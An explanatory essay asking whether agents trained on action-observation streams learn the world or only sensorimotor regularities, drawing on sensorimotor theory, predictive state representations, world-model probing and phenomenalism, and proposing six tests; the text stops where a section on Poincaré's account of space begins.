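# Do agents trained on actions and observations learn the world, or only sensorimotor regularities?

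## Sensorimotor contingencies theory and how agents learn from their own stream

Sensorimotor contingencies theory is an account of perception from psychology and philosophy. A sensorimotor contingency is a lawful relation between what an organism does and how its sensory input then changes. For example, when you turn your head to the left, everything in view slides to the right. According to the theory, to perceive is to use a practised command of such relations. *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (O'Regan and Noë, 2001) gave the theory its standard form, with human sight as the main case. The theory is relevant to artificial agents because many of them learn only from a record of their own actions and the sensor readings that followed. It is an open question whether such an agent comes to represent the space, places and objects around it, or only regularities in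 that record.

O'Regan and Noë introduce the idea by imagining a team of engineers steering a remote-controlled vessel around the wreck of the Titanic. A sea monster has mixed up the connections in the cable to the cameras, sonar, robot arms and motors. The dials and screens now make no sense, and no lever does what it did before. By pressing buttons and watching how the panel changes, the engineers can still work out which buttons move the vessel, which lights come from sensors on its outside and which come from sensors on its arms.

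They think the brain is in the engineers' position. Nothing about a nerve impulse marks it as coming from the eye rather than the ear or the skin. The senses differ in the rules that connect movement to sensation. An artificial agent receives and sends out lists of numbers, and unless a programmer gives it more information, it has only those lists and their order in time. It starts with less knowledge than the engineers, who already know what a camera is and that the vessel moves through water in three dimensions. Roboticists nonetheless treat this as the normal starting point. *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* says the field's various approaches share the assumption that agents learn about themselves and their surroundings by trying actions and evaluating the effects on their sensory input.

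### Two kinds of contingency

On this account, seeing is a way of exploring, more like feeling an object with the hand than receiving a photograph. This exploration follows laws, which O'Regan and Noë classify by their source.

Some sensorimotor contingencies, called apparatus-related contingencies, depend on the perceiver's own sensory apparatus and hold whatever the perceiver is looking at or listening to. When the eye turns, the image shifts and distorts across the retina in a way that depends on the size of the movement and the curvature of the eyeball. When the body moves forward, the image expands, and a blink removes it. Blinking does not affect hearing, but turning the head changes the delay between the two ears, and walking towards a source mainly changes the loudness, not the pitch. According to the theory, these contingencies are a large part of what makes seeing unlike hearing.

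Object-related contingencies come from the thing sensed. As a viewer walks round a cube, its faces appear and disappear in a fixed order, and its image shrinks as the viewer walks away. People born blind who later gained sight through surgery show how much there is to learn here: one was surprised that a round coin changed shape so drastically, into an ellipse, when it turned. O'Regan and Noë identify the visual quality of shape with the set of all distortions the shape would undergo as it or the viewer moved. That set is infinite, but a brain can abstract laws from it, and on their view those laws are the brain's code for shape.

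They match the two kinds, roughly, to psychology's old distinction between sensation and perception. Apparatus-related contingencies underlie sensation, the way stimuli affect the senses, and object-related contingencies underlie perception, the sorting of what is out there into objects and events. The split matters for a learning agent because both kinds arrive mixed together in one unlabeled stream, and an agent could in principle learn everything about its own camera while learning very little about what is in front of it.

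### Mastery and awareness

O'Regan and Noë explain mastery of these laws with the example of a missile homing in on an aeroplane. If the missile turns left, the aeroplane's image shifts right in its camera's view, and if it slows down, the image shrinks. A working guidance system adapts to these changes and stays on target. A faulty one may still receive everything the camera delivers, but it no longer uses it properly. Because mastery consists in using the input properly, it depends on the system's purpose. The same system in a fairground ride, where sudden lunges are the attraction, might have to master a different set of laws.

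Human mastery is practical in the same sense. Nobody can describe how the image of a convex surface changes with every possible eye movement. Yet with new glasses, the room seems to distort for a while whenever the head moves, because the image shifts by unusual amounts. When critics raised the case of paralysed people, O'Regan and Noë answered that perceiving requires knowing how movement would change the input, even if the perceiver isn't moving at the time, and that someone who once controlled their visual input can keep that knowledge. They also compare a person who has adapted to reversing goggles with one who has just put them on. The relation between movement and input is the same for both, but only the first has learned it, and their experiences differ.

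Philosophers disagree about how deeply perception depends on action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* distinguishes instrumental dependence, in which movement is only a means of getting new input, from constitutive dependence, in which action, or the capacity for it, is part of what perceiving is. O'Regan and Noë hold the constitutive view. A robot designer could accept only the instrumental view and still have good reason to let the robot move.

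For O'Regan and Noë, awareness requires more than mastery of sensorimotor contingencies. A driver deep in conversation steers and brakes correctly without noticing that the car ahead is red. As far as the redness goes, they write, the driver is no different from an automatic pilot. The driver becomes aware of the colour by attending to it and using it in thought, speech or planning. O'Regan and Noë apply the same condition to machines, which led the commentators Clark and Toribio to object that a ping-pong robot would then have visual experiences. O'Regan and Noë replied that such a robot is far too simple, but that one which used its mastery in a thoughtful and adaptable way would have at least primitive visual experiences. Much of the controversy over the theory concerns this bold claim. One can set the claim aside, as Clark and Toribio suggest, and keep the theory as an account of where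 perceptual content comes from.

### The world as an outside memory

If seeing is exploring, the perceiver may not need to store much of the scene. O'Regan and Noë call the world an "outside memory" because the perceiver can look at a detail whenever it is needed. People feel that they see everything in front of them at once because whatever they check is there, just as a refrigerator light seems always on because it is on whenever someone opens the door.

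They reject the idea that vision works by building a picture-like or three-dimensional copy of the scene, and that having such a copy would explain seeing. (The image on the retina is already a very good copy, and having it is not enough to make anyone see.) Some of their phrases can be read as denying that there is anything in the head at all, but they say in the same article that brains have “extracted such laws”. When commentators pressed them with evidence that information survives from one eye movement to the next, they agreed that the visual system stores information and that the stored information affects behaviour. They added that knowledge of the laws must itself be represented. More radical enactivists, who want to explain cognition through skilled activity without any mediating knowledge, regard this as conceding the central point.

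So the agent stores the laws relating its movements to its sensations, but not the scene itself. Whether this counts as knowing the world depends on what the laws are about, and the straight line is the best example for examining this.

Suppose the eye fixates the middle of a long horizontal line. The image falls along a great arc at the back of the eye, and the resulting activity in the visual cortex is thick in the middle, where the eye samples most densely, and tapers towards the ends. When the eye moves upwards, off the line, the image falls on a different, smaller arc, sampled mostly by the sparser receptors away from the centre, and the cortical activity becomes thinner and banana-shaped. On the classical view, the line keeps looking straight only because a further mechanism corrects these two patterns until they match.

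If the eye instead moves along the line, the same receptors respond and the activity in the cortex does not change, because a line shifted along its own length coincides with itself. (O'Regan and Noë assume an infinite line so that its ends can be ignored.) This is true however the signals are coded. Scrambling the optic nerve, or crumpling the retina so that the image came out wiggly, might change the pattern of activity, but the pattern would still be the same before and after the movement.

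An agent could therefore detect straightness without an inner picture of anything straight and without knowing how its own sensors are laid out. It would need to notice that the input stays the same when the eye moves in one direction and changes when it moves in others, since a blank wall leaves the input unchanged in every direction. This pattern is both a regularity in the agent's own stream and a geometrical property of the object in front of it, so the distinction between learning the world and learning the stream is less sharp than it first appears.

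An agent can master other regularities without working out where objects are. *Sensorimotor Contingencies* (Pak, 2023) describes how a fielder can catch a fly ball by running so that the ball's image keeps rising at a constant speed and growing at a constant rate. A fielder who maintains both conditions will eventually find the ball arriving in the outstretched hand. The fielder has mastered a contingency, but the strategy does not require an estimate of where the ball is or where it will land.

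### Writing the relation down

Two years after the original article, Philipona, O’Regan and colleagues, in *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, put the relation between action and sensation into a formula:

S = φ(M, E)

Here S is the sensory input, M is the motor command, E is the state of the environment, and φ is the law that connects them. The law has two steps: the command sets the configuration of the body, P = φa(M), and the sensors then deliver a reading that depends on both the body and the environment, S = φb(P, E). An algorithm that controls the body has access only to S and M, not to E or φ.

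The formula generalizes the lesson of the straight line. Suppose the agent's sensors are replaced with others that carry the same information in a different code, so that the agent now receives h(S), where h is any invertible function. Every individual reading may change, but two combinations of command and environment give the same reading after the swap exactly when they did before. Philipona and colleagues prove that only this pattern of coincidences survives every change of code. They illustrate it with a light sensor of unknown make in a world that contains a single lamp. The sensor's readings depend on its make, but they are equal everywhere on a sphere around the lamp because of the physics alone.

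The formula also shows the difficulty, which is that a change in S may come from M or from E, and the agent receives only the result. Henri Poincaré had already suggested a way to tell the two apart, by asking which changes a creature can cancel by moving. Some formal versions of the theory leave the difficulty out. Pak describes a linear version in which the current sensory state is a vector and each action is a matrix that multiplies it to give the next state. It assumes that only the agent's actions change what the agent senses, which amounts to holding E constant, so it cannot represent a door that somebody else opens. Pak calls the extension to a changing environment an open area of research.

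Maye and Engel, who used the theory to control robots, chose probabilities instead. If E is hidden and may change, the same command in what looks like the same situation will sometimes give one reading and sometimes another. A contingency then becomes a distribution over the next observation, given the recent actions and observations:

P(o at t+1 | a at t, o at t, a at t−1, o at t−1, …)

where o stands for an observation, a for an action and t for the time step. Their controller estimates these probabilities with a set of Markov models, which here means tables of how often each observation has followed a given action in a given recent context. Prediction also let their robot plan. Its actions did not take effect at once, so it had to look ahead, and it learned to avoid obstacles it had met before and to move without wasting energy.

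An invented example shows what the history does in this formula. A robot moves up and down a corridor ten cells long, and its only sensor is a bumper that registers contact when the robot pushes against the end wall. If the robot is equally likely to be in any of the ten cells and knows only that it is touching nothing, the probability of contact on the next forward move is one in ten. If instead it has just touched the wall and then backed off three cells, the next three forward moves will pass without contact and the fourth will certainly produce it. The history therefore predicts contact as well as the hidden position would. A learner could use the history by storing a table of histories and their outcomes, or by keeping a single number that tracks its distance from the wall. The two methods predict equally well if the table is long enough. Only the number represents place in any ordinary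 sense, and nobody can tell from the predictions alone which method the robot uses.

### How an artificial agent learns

Research on artificial agents describes the same situation in different terms. In *Scaling to Adapt* (2026), an agent is a system that chooses actions to accomplish a task, and the environment is the world or simulator it interacts with. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the positions and velocities of all the objects. The agent receives an observation, often a camera image, and takes an action. The state then changes, and the agent receives a new observation. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) writes this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical framework in which the next state depends on the present state and the action, and the agent observes only part of the state. The environment state corresponds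 to E in S = φ(M, E), except that it usually includes the agent's own body. Actions also differ from M. M fixes the body's posture outright, whereas an action such as "turn left" changes whatever posture the body already had, so the agent has to add up its past actions to know its current posture.

Many agents also receive a reward, a number that measures how well they are doing. In reinforcement learning, the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Reward alone can produce skilled behaviour, as with the fielder, without producing any explicit prediction. A world model is a learned model that predicts what will follow from a given situation and action. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model and improves its behaviour by imagining future scenarios inside it. With a single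 configuration, Dreamer outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks, and it collected diamonds in the game *Minecraft* without learning from any human data.

The simplest kind of world model predicts observations directly. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) defines it as a probability distribution over the next observation given the interaction history and the current action. This is Maye and Engel's contingency with a neural network in place of the tables. Training uses neither human labels nor the environment state. The network predicts the next observation from a stretch of recorded history and an action, and the training procedure compares this prediction with the observation that came next and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the error.

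However, the model's inputs must include actions. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that has learned the sequence of a traffic light and may predict green, yellow and red accurately without having learned how anyone could change the sequence. A model that takes actions as input at least has a chance to learn what its own interventions do, which is the kind of relation the 2001 theory is about.

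Raw histories soon become too long to process, so most designs compress them into a latent state, an internal vector that summarises what the model has observed so far. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this state as meant to hold the information needed to predict the future. In the corridor, the number that tracks the distance to the wall would be a good latent state. Experiments are needed to show whether a network trained on prediction learns a state this simple.

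*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies a model with an encoder and a predictor. The encoder turns each camera image into a vector. The predictor estimates the next vector from the last few vectors and actions, and training reduces the gap between that estimate and the vector the encoder actually produces. Because the encoder also produces the target, it could make prediction perfect but useless by giving every image the same vector. The designers therefore add a penalty that keeps the vectors spread out. When Wang and colleagues removed the penalty, the success rate on PushT, a simulated task of pushing a block on a flat surface, dropped from 49.3% to 2.0%.

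This system chooses its actions by planning. It encodes a picture of the goal as a vector, runs many candidate action sequences through the predictor, and picks the one whose predicted end state is closest to that vector. After carrying out the chosen actions, it plans again.

### Probes, and information that goes unused

A latent state is a list of perhaps a few hundred unlabelled numbers. To find out what it contains, researchers train a small model, called a probe, to predict some known quantity from the latent state while the large model stays frozen. The experimenter, unlike the agent, has access to the simulator and can record the true position of every object at each step. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which the probe is trained on 80% of the recorded episodes and tested on the remaining 20%. Episodes are kept whole in the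 split because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and a probe could otherwise score well by memorizing them. Researchers also train a control probe on shuffled targets, which shows the score to expect when the latent states and targets are unrelated. They often report the result as R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average, and negative for doing worse.

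The kind of probe also matters. *LeWorldModel* (2026) explains that a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the numbers, tests whether the information is easily accessible, while a non-linear probe tests whether it is present at all, even if it is hard to extract. A powerful enough probe can do much of the computation itself, so success with a linear probe is stronger evidence of what the model has learned.

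Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models trained on the Atari games *Breakout* and *Pong*, using 10,000 frames per game and the true positions from the console's memory. In *Breakout*, a linear probe on the model called IRIS recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85, its vertical position with 0.58 and the paddle's position with more than 0.99. The same probe on raw pixels also scored above 0.99 for the paddle, so IRIS's paddle score is not evidence of learning. For the ball's horizontal position, the raw pixels scored only −1.31, so the model did extract something there. Most of that gain came from the stage that compresses single frames, which reached 0.83, while the stage that predicts what happens next added 0.02.

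None of these scores shows that the model uses what the probe finds. The experimenter trains the probe, which will pick up anything that correlates with the target, even if nothing later in the network depends on it. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found this in a network that solves Sudokus, mazes and abstract visual puzzles. Linear probes could read many task variables from the network's internal states, but erasing the directions they identified affected performance only weakly, or about as much as random erasures did.

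Information can also be present in a form that the rest of the system cannot use. Wang and colleagues trained several versions of their model on PushT, some with an added objective of predicting actions. Excluding the version without the penalty, the probe scores for state and action differed by at most 0.03 in R² between versions, while the success rate ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. The planner picks whichever plan ends nearest the goal's vector, so it can choose a bad plan over a good one even when a probe can read the block's position accurately from both. *LeWorldModel* reports a similar mismatch on a two-room navigation task, where its model equalled or beat a rival on every probe but planned worse.

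The remedy is to alter the latent state and see what changes. Zhang pushed IRIS's internal states along the direction that the probe had found for the ball and measured how far the model's predictions moved. Larger pushes produced larger changes, with a correlation of 0.97. This is limited evidence, because a larger push in almost any direction would disturb the output more, and Zhang didn't check whether the predicted ball moved to the matching place. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard. After a single edit, the model should follow the intended course without further intervention, and the outcome should differ from what follows no edit, a random edit or an edit towards the wrong target. For the ball in *Breakout*, that would mean shifting its encoded position slightly to the left and finding that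 the imagined ball continues from there as the model runs.

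## What would show that an agent has learned the world

Experimenters can use probes and edits to find out what a latent state contains and whether the model uses it. To interpret the results, they first have to decide what the state would need to contain for the agent to count as having learned the world. It isn't obvious that learning the world differs from learning only sensorimotor regularities, because an agent that could predict every consequence of everything it might do would seem to have nothing left to learn.

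### When predictions are enough

Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001), in *Predictive Representations of State*, made this thought exact. They start from if-then questions about the future: if the agent took these actions in this order, how likely is it that it would receive these observations? (Their own word for such a question is "test".) For a history h and a question t, the answer is

P(t | h) = P(ht) / P(h)

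where P(h) is the probability of the observations in the history, given its actions, and P(ht) is the same probability for the history followed by the question. A predictive state is a list of answers to a few chosen questions,

p(h) = [P(t1 | h), …, P(tq | h)]

from which one can calculate the answer to every other question. In the linear version, each further answer is a weighted sum of the entries. When the agent takes action a and observes o, it updates the list by

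P(ti | hao) = P(a o ti | h) / P(ao | h)

Both terms on the right are answers from the old list, so the agent only has to refer to actions and observations. Littman and colleagues prove that if a partially observable Markov decision process with n hidden states can describe the environment, a linear predictive state needs at most n questions.

Their example has five positions in a row. The action "float" moves the system one place left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the right-hand end. The observation is always 0, except that the agent receives a 1 if it resets when the system is already at that end. Straight after a reset, another reset gives a 1 for certain. After one or two floats the probability is 0.5, after three or four it is 0.375, and it sinks towards 0.2 as the floats continue. A model that remembers only a fixed number of past steps can't get this exactly right, because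 it eventually loses count of the floats. Two questions are enough: how likely is a 1 if the agent resets now, and how likely is it if the agent floats once and then resets? After one float the answers are 0.5 and 0.5, and after two they are 0.5 and 0.375, so the pair separates two situations that look the same on the first answer alone. (Updating this pair takes a non-linear rule. The linear version needs five questions, one for each position.)

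So an agent that answers all such questions correctly has a state that is sufficient for prediction, but having such a state can be trivial. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025), which studies world models as test environments for AI agents, proves that the complete record of past actions and observations is itself a valid world model. Many other models generate exactly the same stream, so they differ in how much they compress and what they discard.

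### Two rings that no agent can tell apart

Suppose one robot is in a circular corridor of four cells, painted red, green, blue and yellow, and another is in a circular corridor of eight cells, painted with the same four colours in the same order, twice round. Each robot can step clockwise or anticlockwise, and its sensor reports the colour of its cell. If both robots start on red and make the same moves, they will always be on cells of the same colour, because each cell in the long corridor has the same colour as the cell opposite it, and neighbours of the same colours. A perfect predictor for one corridor is therefore a perfect predictor for the other, and no stream of actions and observations, however long, can show which corridor a robot is in.

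Weinstein and LaValle (2024) prove in *Equivalent Environments and Covering Spaces for Robots* that if one space can be wrapped onto another so that starting points, movements and sensor readings all match, a robot will receive the same stream of readings in both. A line wraps onto a circle this way, so a robot going round a circle can never rule out that it is on an endless straight road with repeating scenery.

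The result assumes that the robot cannot leave marks. If it could drop a pebble on the red cell and walk four cells clockwise, it would find the pebble again in the short corridor but not in the long one. The robot could also tell the corridors apart if somebody repainted one of the long corridor's two red cells white. It could then distinguish the two green cells by stepping back to see whether the cell behind is red or white, and from there work out all eight positions. *An Internal Model Principle For Robots* (2024) proves a theorem about environments that, like the repainted corridor, have no interchangeable places. Under mild conditions, the smallest set of states needed to predict the robot's readings has exactly the structure of the environment.

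In these environments, an agent that learned all the regularities of its stream in the most compact form would have learned the structure of the world. Where interchangeable places remain, the agent could never have evidence that tells them apart. In *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, Ay and Löhr (2016) separate what an outside observer can distinguish in the world from what the agent can access. They call the accessible part the agent's *Umwelt*, a term from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll. It would be unfair to fault the robot in the unpainted corridor for representing four positions when the simulator has eight.

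The contrast between the world and mere regularities matters, then, only for learners with limited experience and memory, which includes all real learners. In the corridor of four cells, with two possible moves from each cell, there are 1,048,576 sequences of twenty moves. One agent might store the outcome of each sequence separately, while another tracks which cell it is in, using eight rules, one for each move from each cell. If each agent has tried only ten thousand sequences, about 99% remain untried. The agent that stores outcomes has no answer for any of these, while the agent that tracks its cell gets them all right. Finding the compact form is hard in practice. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* splits the task into a discovery problem, finding the right set of questions, and a learning problem, estimating the numbers needed to answer them and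 update the answers.

### Possibilities of sensation

Philosophers argued about a similar question long before such agents existed. Phenomenalism is the view that claims about physical objects are ultimately claims about actual and possible sensations. John Stuart Mill defended a version of it in 1865, in *The Psychological Theory of the Belief in an External World*, a chapter of his book on the philosopher William Hamilton. Mill sees a piece of white paper on a table and goes into another room. He still believes the paper is there, and when he examines this belief, he finds only the conviction that he would have the same sensations if he went back. He concludes that matter is "a Permanent Possibility of Sensation".

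These possibilities come in groups, so how a thing looks indicates how it would feel. They also change whether or not anybody is watching, as when a fire goes out or corn ripens. Other people share the possibilities but not Mill's sensations, and he thinks this is what finally makes the possibilities seem more real than the sensations.

A network trained to predict the next observation from a history and an action learns what it would observe if it took different actions. In a way, the perceiver in O'Regan and Noë's sensorimotor theory learns this too. They name Donald MacKay's work as their main inspiration, and MacKay's example was a hand resting on a bottle. The hand may be receiving very little sensation at that moment, but the person still feels a whole bottle because the brain is prepared for what would follow if the hand slid up to the narrower neck or down to the rough edge of the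 label.

C. I. Lewis, an American philosopher who wrote after Mill, stated the possibilities as conditionals. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis*, the claim that there is a doorknob in front of someone implies that if they seemed to see a doorknob and seemed to reach out and grasp it, they would in all probability seem to feel something hard and round. Lewis held that the claim entails an indefinitely large set of such conditionals, and that this set is its whole empirical meaning.

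Roderick Chisholm objected in 1948 that no claim about an object entails any such conditional. If one claim entails another, adding further information cannot undo the entailment. But suppose we add that the person's fingers are permanently anaesthetised. The doorknob is still there, and it is no longer true that reaching out would probably produce a feeling of something hard and round. The claim about the doorknob therefore has consequences for sensation only when combined with claims about the observer's state, which are also claims about a physical thing.

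Lewis replied in *Professor Chisholm and empiricism* (1948) that a feeling can be probable given the doorknob and improbable given the doorknob and the numb fingers, without contradiction. This is true of probabilities, but it doesn't defend the entailment, which Chisholm had attacked. Lewis's better reply was that people can usually tell when their fingers are numb, for instance because they tingle, and are then in a different sensory situation to which a different conditional applies. If the numbness is recent and hasn't affected their experience, it is still reasonable for them to expect to feel the doorknob, though the expectation will occasionally fail, as probabilistic expectations do. W. V. Quine concluded instead from Chisholm's case that claims about objects can be tested against experience only in groups.

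The formula S = φ(M, E) shows what is at stake for a learning agent. If the environment E stays fixed, there is a single law linking the motor command M to the sensory input S. Every change in E replaces that law with another. Suppose that a sensor slides along a rail and reports how far ahead of it a lamp is, so that

S = E − M

where M is the sensor's position and E is the lamp's. With the lamp at 5, the sensor reads 3 when it is at position 2. An agent could learn all such pairs of positions and readings by heart, and every one of them would be wrong once somebody moved the lamp to 7. An agent that had learned the formula could take one reading, work out where the lamp now is, and predict the readings everywhere else.

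Chisholm's numb fingers correspond to a fault in the sensor, which changes φ itself. Suppose the lamp is back at 5 but the sensor now reports half the true distance. At position 2 it reads 1.5, which would put the lamp at 3.5. At position 1 it reads 2, which would put the lamp at 3. One reading is not enough to tell a moved lamp from a faulty sensor, but two are, provided the lamp stays still in between. The agent has to revise its beliefs about the lamp and its own sensor together, which is Quine's point. Lewis is still partly right, because the agent works this out from its own stream, and Littman and colleagues showed that predictions based on the whole history capture everything the stream could reveal. Chisholm's objection defeats the short conditionals that an agent with little memory would learn.

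### Constancy, and things that exist unperceived

Even if all the evidence is in the stream, an agent's states might still be about the stream and not about the lamp. Tyler Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), argues that perceptual constancies separate perceiving an object from merely registering a stimulus. A person walking away casts a smaller and smaller image on the viewer's retina but doesn't seem to shrink. The viewer's visual system has states that stay the same when the person's size stays the same, even though the stimulation varies. A plant that turns towards the light registers it without perceiving a lamp. On the rail, a state that followed the reading S would only register the stimulus. A state that stayed at 5 as the sensor moved, and changed to 7 when the lamp moved, would have constancy.

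P. F. Strawson set a higher standard in *Individuals* (1959). He imagined a being whose experience consisted only of sounds, and considered whether it could think of a sound as continuing unheard. He argued that it would need something like space, where the unheard sound could be. He suggested a continuous background tone whose pitch varied as the being "moved", so that each pitch would serve as a place. Gareth Evans replied in "Things Without the Mind" (1980) that an orderly pattern of sounds is still not enough. To think of something as existing unperceived, the being has to understand that what it perceives depends both on what is there and on its own position. Evans also thought that if a conditional about what one would perceive is true, there must be something that makes it true.

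Burge thinks that Strawson and Evans ask too much. Bees and human infants have perceptual constancies, but they probably have no theory of why things go out of view. In an artificial agent, an experimenter can test for constancy, Burge's standard, while the object is in view. To apply Strawson's and Evans's standard, the experimenter has to hide the object and test whether the agent still represents its location and relates that location to its own position.

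### Three readings of the sensorimotor theory

Defenders of the sensorimotor theory disagree about whether it involves such inner states. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), argue that basic perception and action involve no representations. Myin, Zahidi and Degenaar, in *Perceptual presence enacted*, apply this idea to the sensorimotor theory. They accept that an organism has to be sensitive to the statistical structure of its surroundings, but deny that it must contain a model of that structure. Just as the planets follow Newton's laws without containing a description of them, an animal can be attuned to a tree simply by acting in ways that suit the tree's properties. If the attunement is wrong, further interaction will usually correct it, as when an animal mistakes the reflection of a fly for a fly and finds out when it tries to catch it.

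Myin and colleagues were replying to the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who in 2014 combined sensorimotor theory with predictive processing, the view that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. On Seth's account, mastering sensorimotor contingencies means having a model that predicts how the input would change if the perceiver acted in various ways, including ways it never does. A tomato looks solid because the model covers how it would look from behind. This version of the theory is the closest to a world model in machine learning.

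Lee and Millar (2025), in *Mechanisms of skillful interaction*, call the resulting difficulty the "representation challenge". The most promising accounts of how a brain could implement the theory seem to rely on the representations that many of its defenders reject. They consider three responses. The first is to give up the idea that perceiving is fundamentally a relation to the world. The second is to deny that models like Seth's really contain representations. The third is to hold that perceiving is such a relation and that representations in the brain make it possible.

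Lee and Millar also describe a demanding standard for calling something a representation. Its structure must correspond to the structure of its target, as a map's does; the system must use that correspondence to guide its behaviour; and the system must adjust the structure when a mismatch makes the behaviour fail. This answers the comparison with the planets, at least in principle, because the solar system contains no copy of Newton's laws that guides its motion and is corrected after an error. An experimenter can check the first two conditions in an artificial agent with probes and edits.

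On the remaining reading, which comes from the work of Philipona and O'Regan, space and objects are the few quantities that make an agent's sensorimotor laws simple, and an inner state would be a state of those quantities. Henri Poincaré had written, in a passage that O'Regan and Noë quote, that to localise an object is to represent the movements needed to reach it, or more exactly the muscular sensations that go with them, which requires no prior idea of space. If the lamp and the sensor can each be in ten positions, a full table has a hundred entries. The rule S = E − M replaces the table, and an agent that used it would have to keep track of one number, E, besides its own position, M. E is the position of the lamp, whether or not the agent started with any notion of position. Philipona and O'Regan worked the idea out for space itself, using the movements by which an agent can cancel changes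 in its surroundings.

This last reading makes the original question easiest to test, because it predicts that a good learner under pressure to use few resources will arrive at quantities an experimenter can recognise. Hutto and Myin's reading makes no such prediction, and would allow for an agent that did everything right even though no probe found a map in it.

### Six tests

Six tests follow from these arguments. Three come from the sensorimotor theory itself and concern the agent's body, its sensors and how it uses what it has learned.

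O'Regan and Noë's two kinds of contingency imply that a perceiver can separate its body from the world. An experimenter can test this by turning first the agent and then the room, so that the camera image changes in almost the same way, and comparing the changes in the agent's latent state. The agent passes if one part of its state tracks its own movements and another tracks the surroundings. Accurate prediction does not guarantee this separation. *G-systems and 4E Cognitive Science* (2025) points out that the standard mathematical model of an agent in an environment does not mark where the body ends. An agent that fails may predict well in familiar rooms but will have to relearn how its own camera behaves in new ones. Passing is limited evidence that an agent has learned the world, because it does not require any notion of objects.

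The example of the straight line suggests testing whether an agent's knowledge survives a change of sensors. If the agent has learned a property of space, what it has learned should not depend on how its sensors encode their signals. The experimenter scrambles the inputs or replaces the sensor, and measures how long the agent takes to recover. Recovery need not be immediate, since people wearing reversing goggles also take time to adapt. But the agent should recover much faster than an untrained agent would learn, because it only has to find out how the new signals relate to what it already knows. If it takes just as long, its knowledge was tied to the old signals. An agent could also pass without having learned anything about space, since a designer can build a network that ignores the order of its inputs.

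The theory also ties mastery to purpose, and awareness to the use of that mastery in thought and planning, which suggests testing the agent on new tasks in the same world. The fielder who keeps the ball's image rising steadily can catch it, but could not tell a team-mate where it will land. Learners can also be designed to be narrow in this way. *Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model* (2014) presents a method for learning particular predictions without a model that could answer every question. An agent that handles new goals with little or no further training has knowledge that goes beyond the task it was trained on. Failure is harder to interpret, because the fault may lie in the planner or in the form of the knowledge. In the block-pushing experiments by Wang and colleagues, probes could recover the block's position even from versions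 of the model that planned badly.

The other three tests come from critics of the theory, or from results that it does not rely on. One, drawn from Mill's paper and from Strawson's and Evans's standard, checks whether the agent keeps track of what is out of view. The experimenter hides an object for longer than the agent's store of recent images lasts, then checks whether the latent state still holds the object's position and whether the object reappears where it should. In a harder version, the hidden object changes, like Mill's fire burning down. O'Regan and Noë's perceiver could fail this test and still perceive, because it treats the world as an outside memory and can look again. Failure would show that the agent knows only what is in front of it, which would count against its having learned permanent objects but not against its mastery of what is in view. An agent that passes has at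 least a state that outlasts the sensation. To meet Evans's standard too, the agent would have to predict when its own movement will bring the object back into view.

The test that follows from predictive states is whether an agent gives one state to many histories, and it bears most directly on whether the agent has learned the world or only a collection of regularities. In the corridor of four cells, one step clockwise and three steps anticlockwise lead to the same place, so an agent that tracks places should end up in the same latent state, or in states that it treats alike. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the criterion that histories belong together when they agree in their predictions for the core questions. An agent that keeps such histories apart has something like the table of a million sequences. An agent can also merge histories that have different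 futures, as a robot would if it confused the two green cells in the repainted corridor. Both errors can go unnoticed if the experimenter scores only the next observation, and researchers have since developed measures that count them separately. An agent that passes has found as much of its environment's structure as its stream can reveal.

One test is whether an agent represents things it cannot control, since Chisholm's objection and Mill's ripening corn both concern changes the agent did not make. Sensorimotor theory defines contingencies by what follows from the agent's own actions, so critics have reason to suspect that an agent trained on them will learn little beyond its own powers. But O'Regan and Noë also include the changes that occur when the object moves, so the theory does not imply that the agent must fail. The experimenter adds something that moves by itself, such as a ball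 or another agent, and probes for its position. The result is most informative when the added object does not affect the reward, because otherwise the agent might track it only as a cue for what to do. Failure would mean that the agent had learned what it can bring about but does not model changes it doesn't cause, such as somebody else opening a door.

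## Finding space through unknown sensors and motors

In *Science and Hypothesis*, Poincaré explains where the idea of space comes from by asking which sensory changes people can cancel by moving. If an object moves to the left, a person can restore their earlier sensations by turning their eyes to bring its image back to the same point on the retina. If the object turns from red to blue instead, no movement will bring the red back. Poincaré calls changes in an object that people can cancel by moving "changes of position" and all others "changes of state". Later writers call the cancellable changes "compensable".

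The sorting works because people can already tell their own movements from outside events. Their movements are voluntary and come with muscular sensations.

Movement also connects experiences that have nothing else in common. A red ball and a blue box that each move a metre to the left produce different sensations, but the two changes count as the same displacement because the same movement of the body cancels both. Poincaré concluded that a motionless being could never acquire the idea of space, since it would have no reason to distinguish changes of position from changes of state. He also thought that there would be no geometry without solid bodies, because an observer can't recover the old view of a body that changes shape as it moves. Albert Einstein endorsed this account in his *Princeton Lectures*.

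### Counting the dimensions of space

A computer connected to an unknown body has a record of the commands it sends but no muscular sensations. Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is there something out there?*, showed how a simulated organism could use its record of commands to work out how many dimensions its space has. The method relies on counting, which is easiest to follow in a small invented example.

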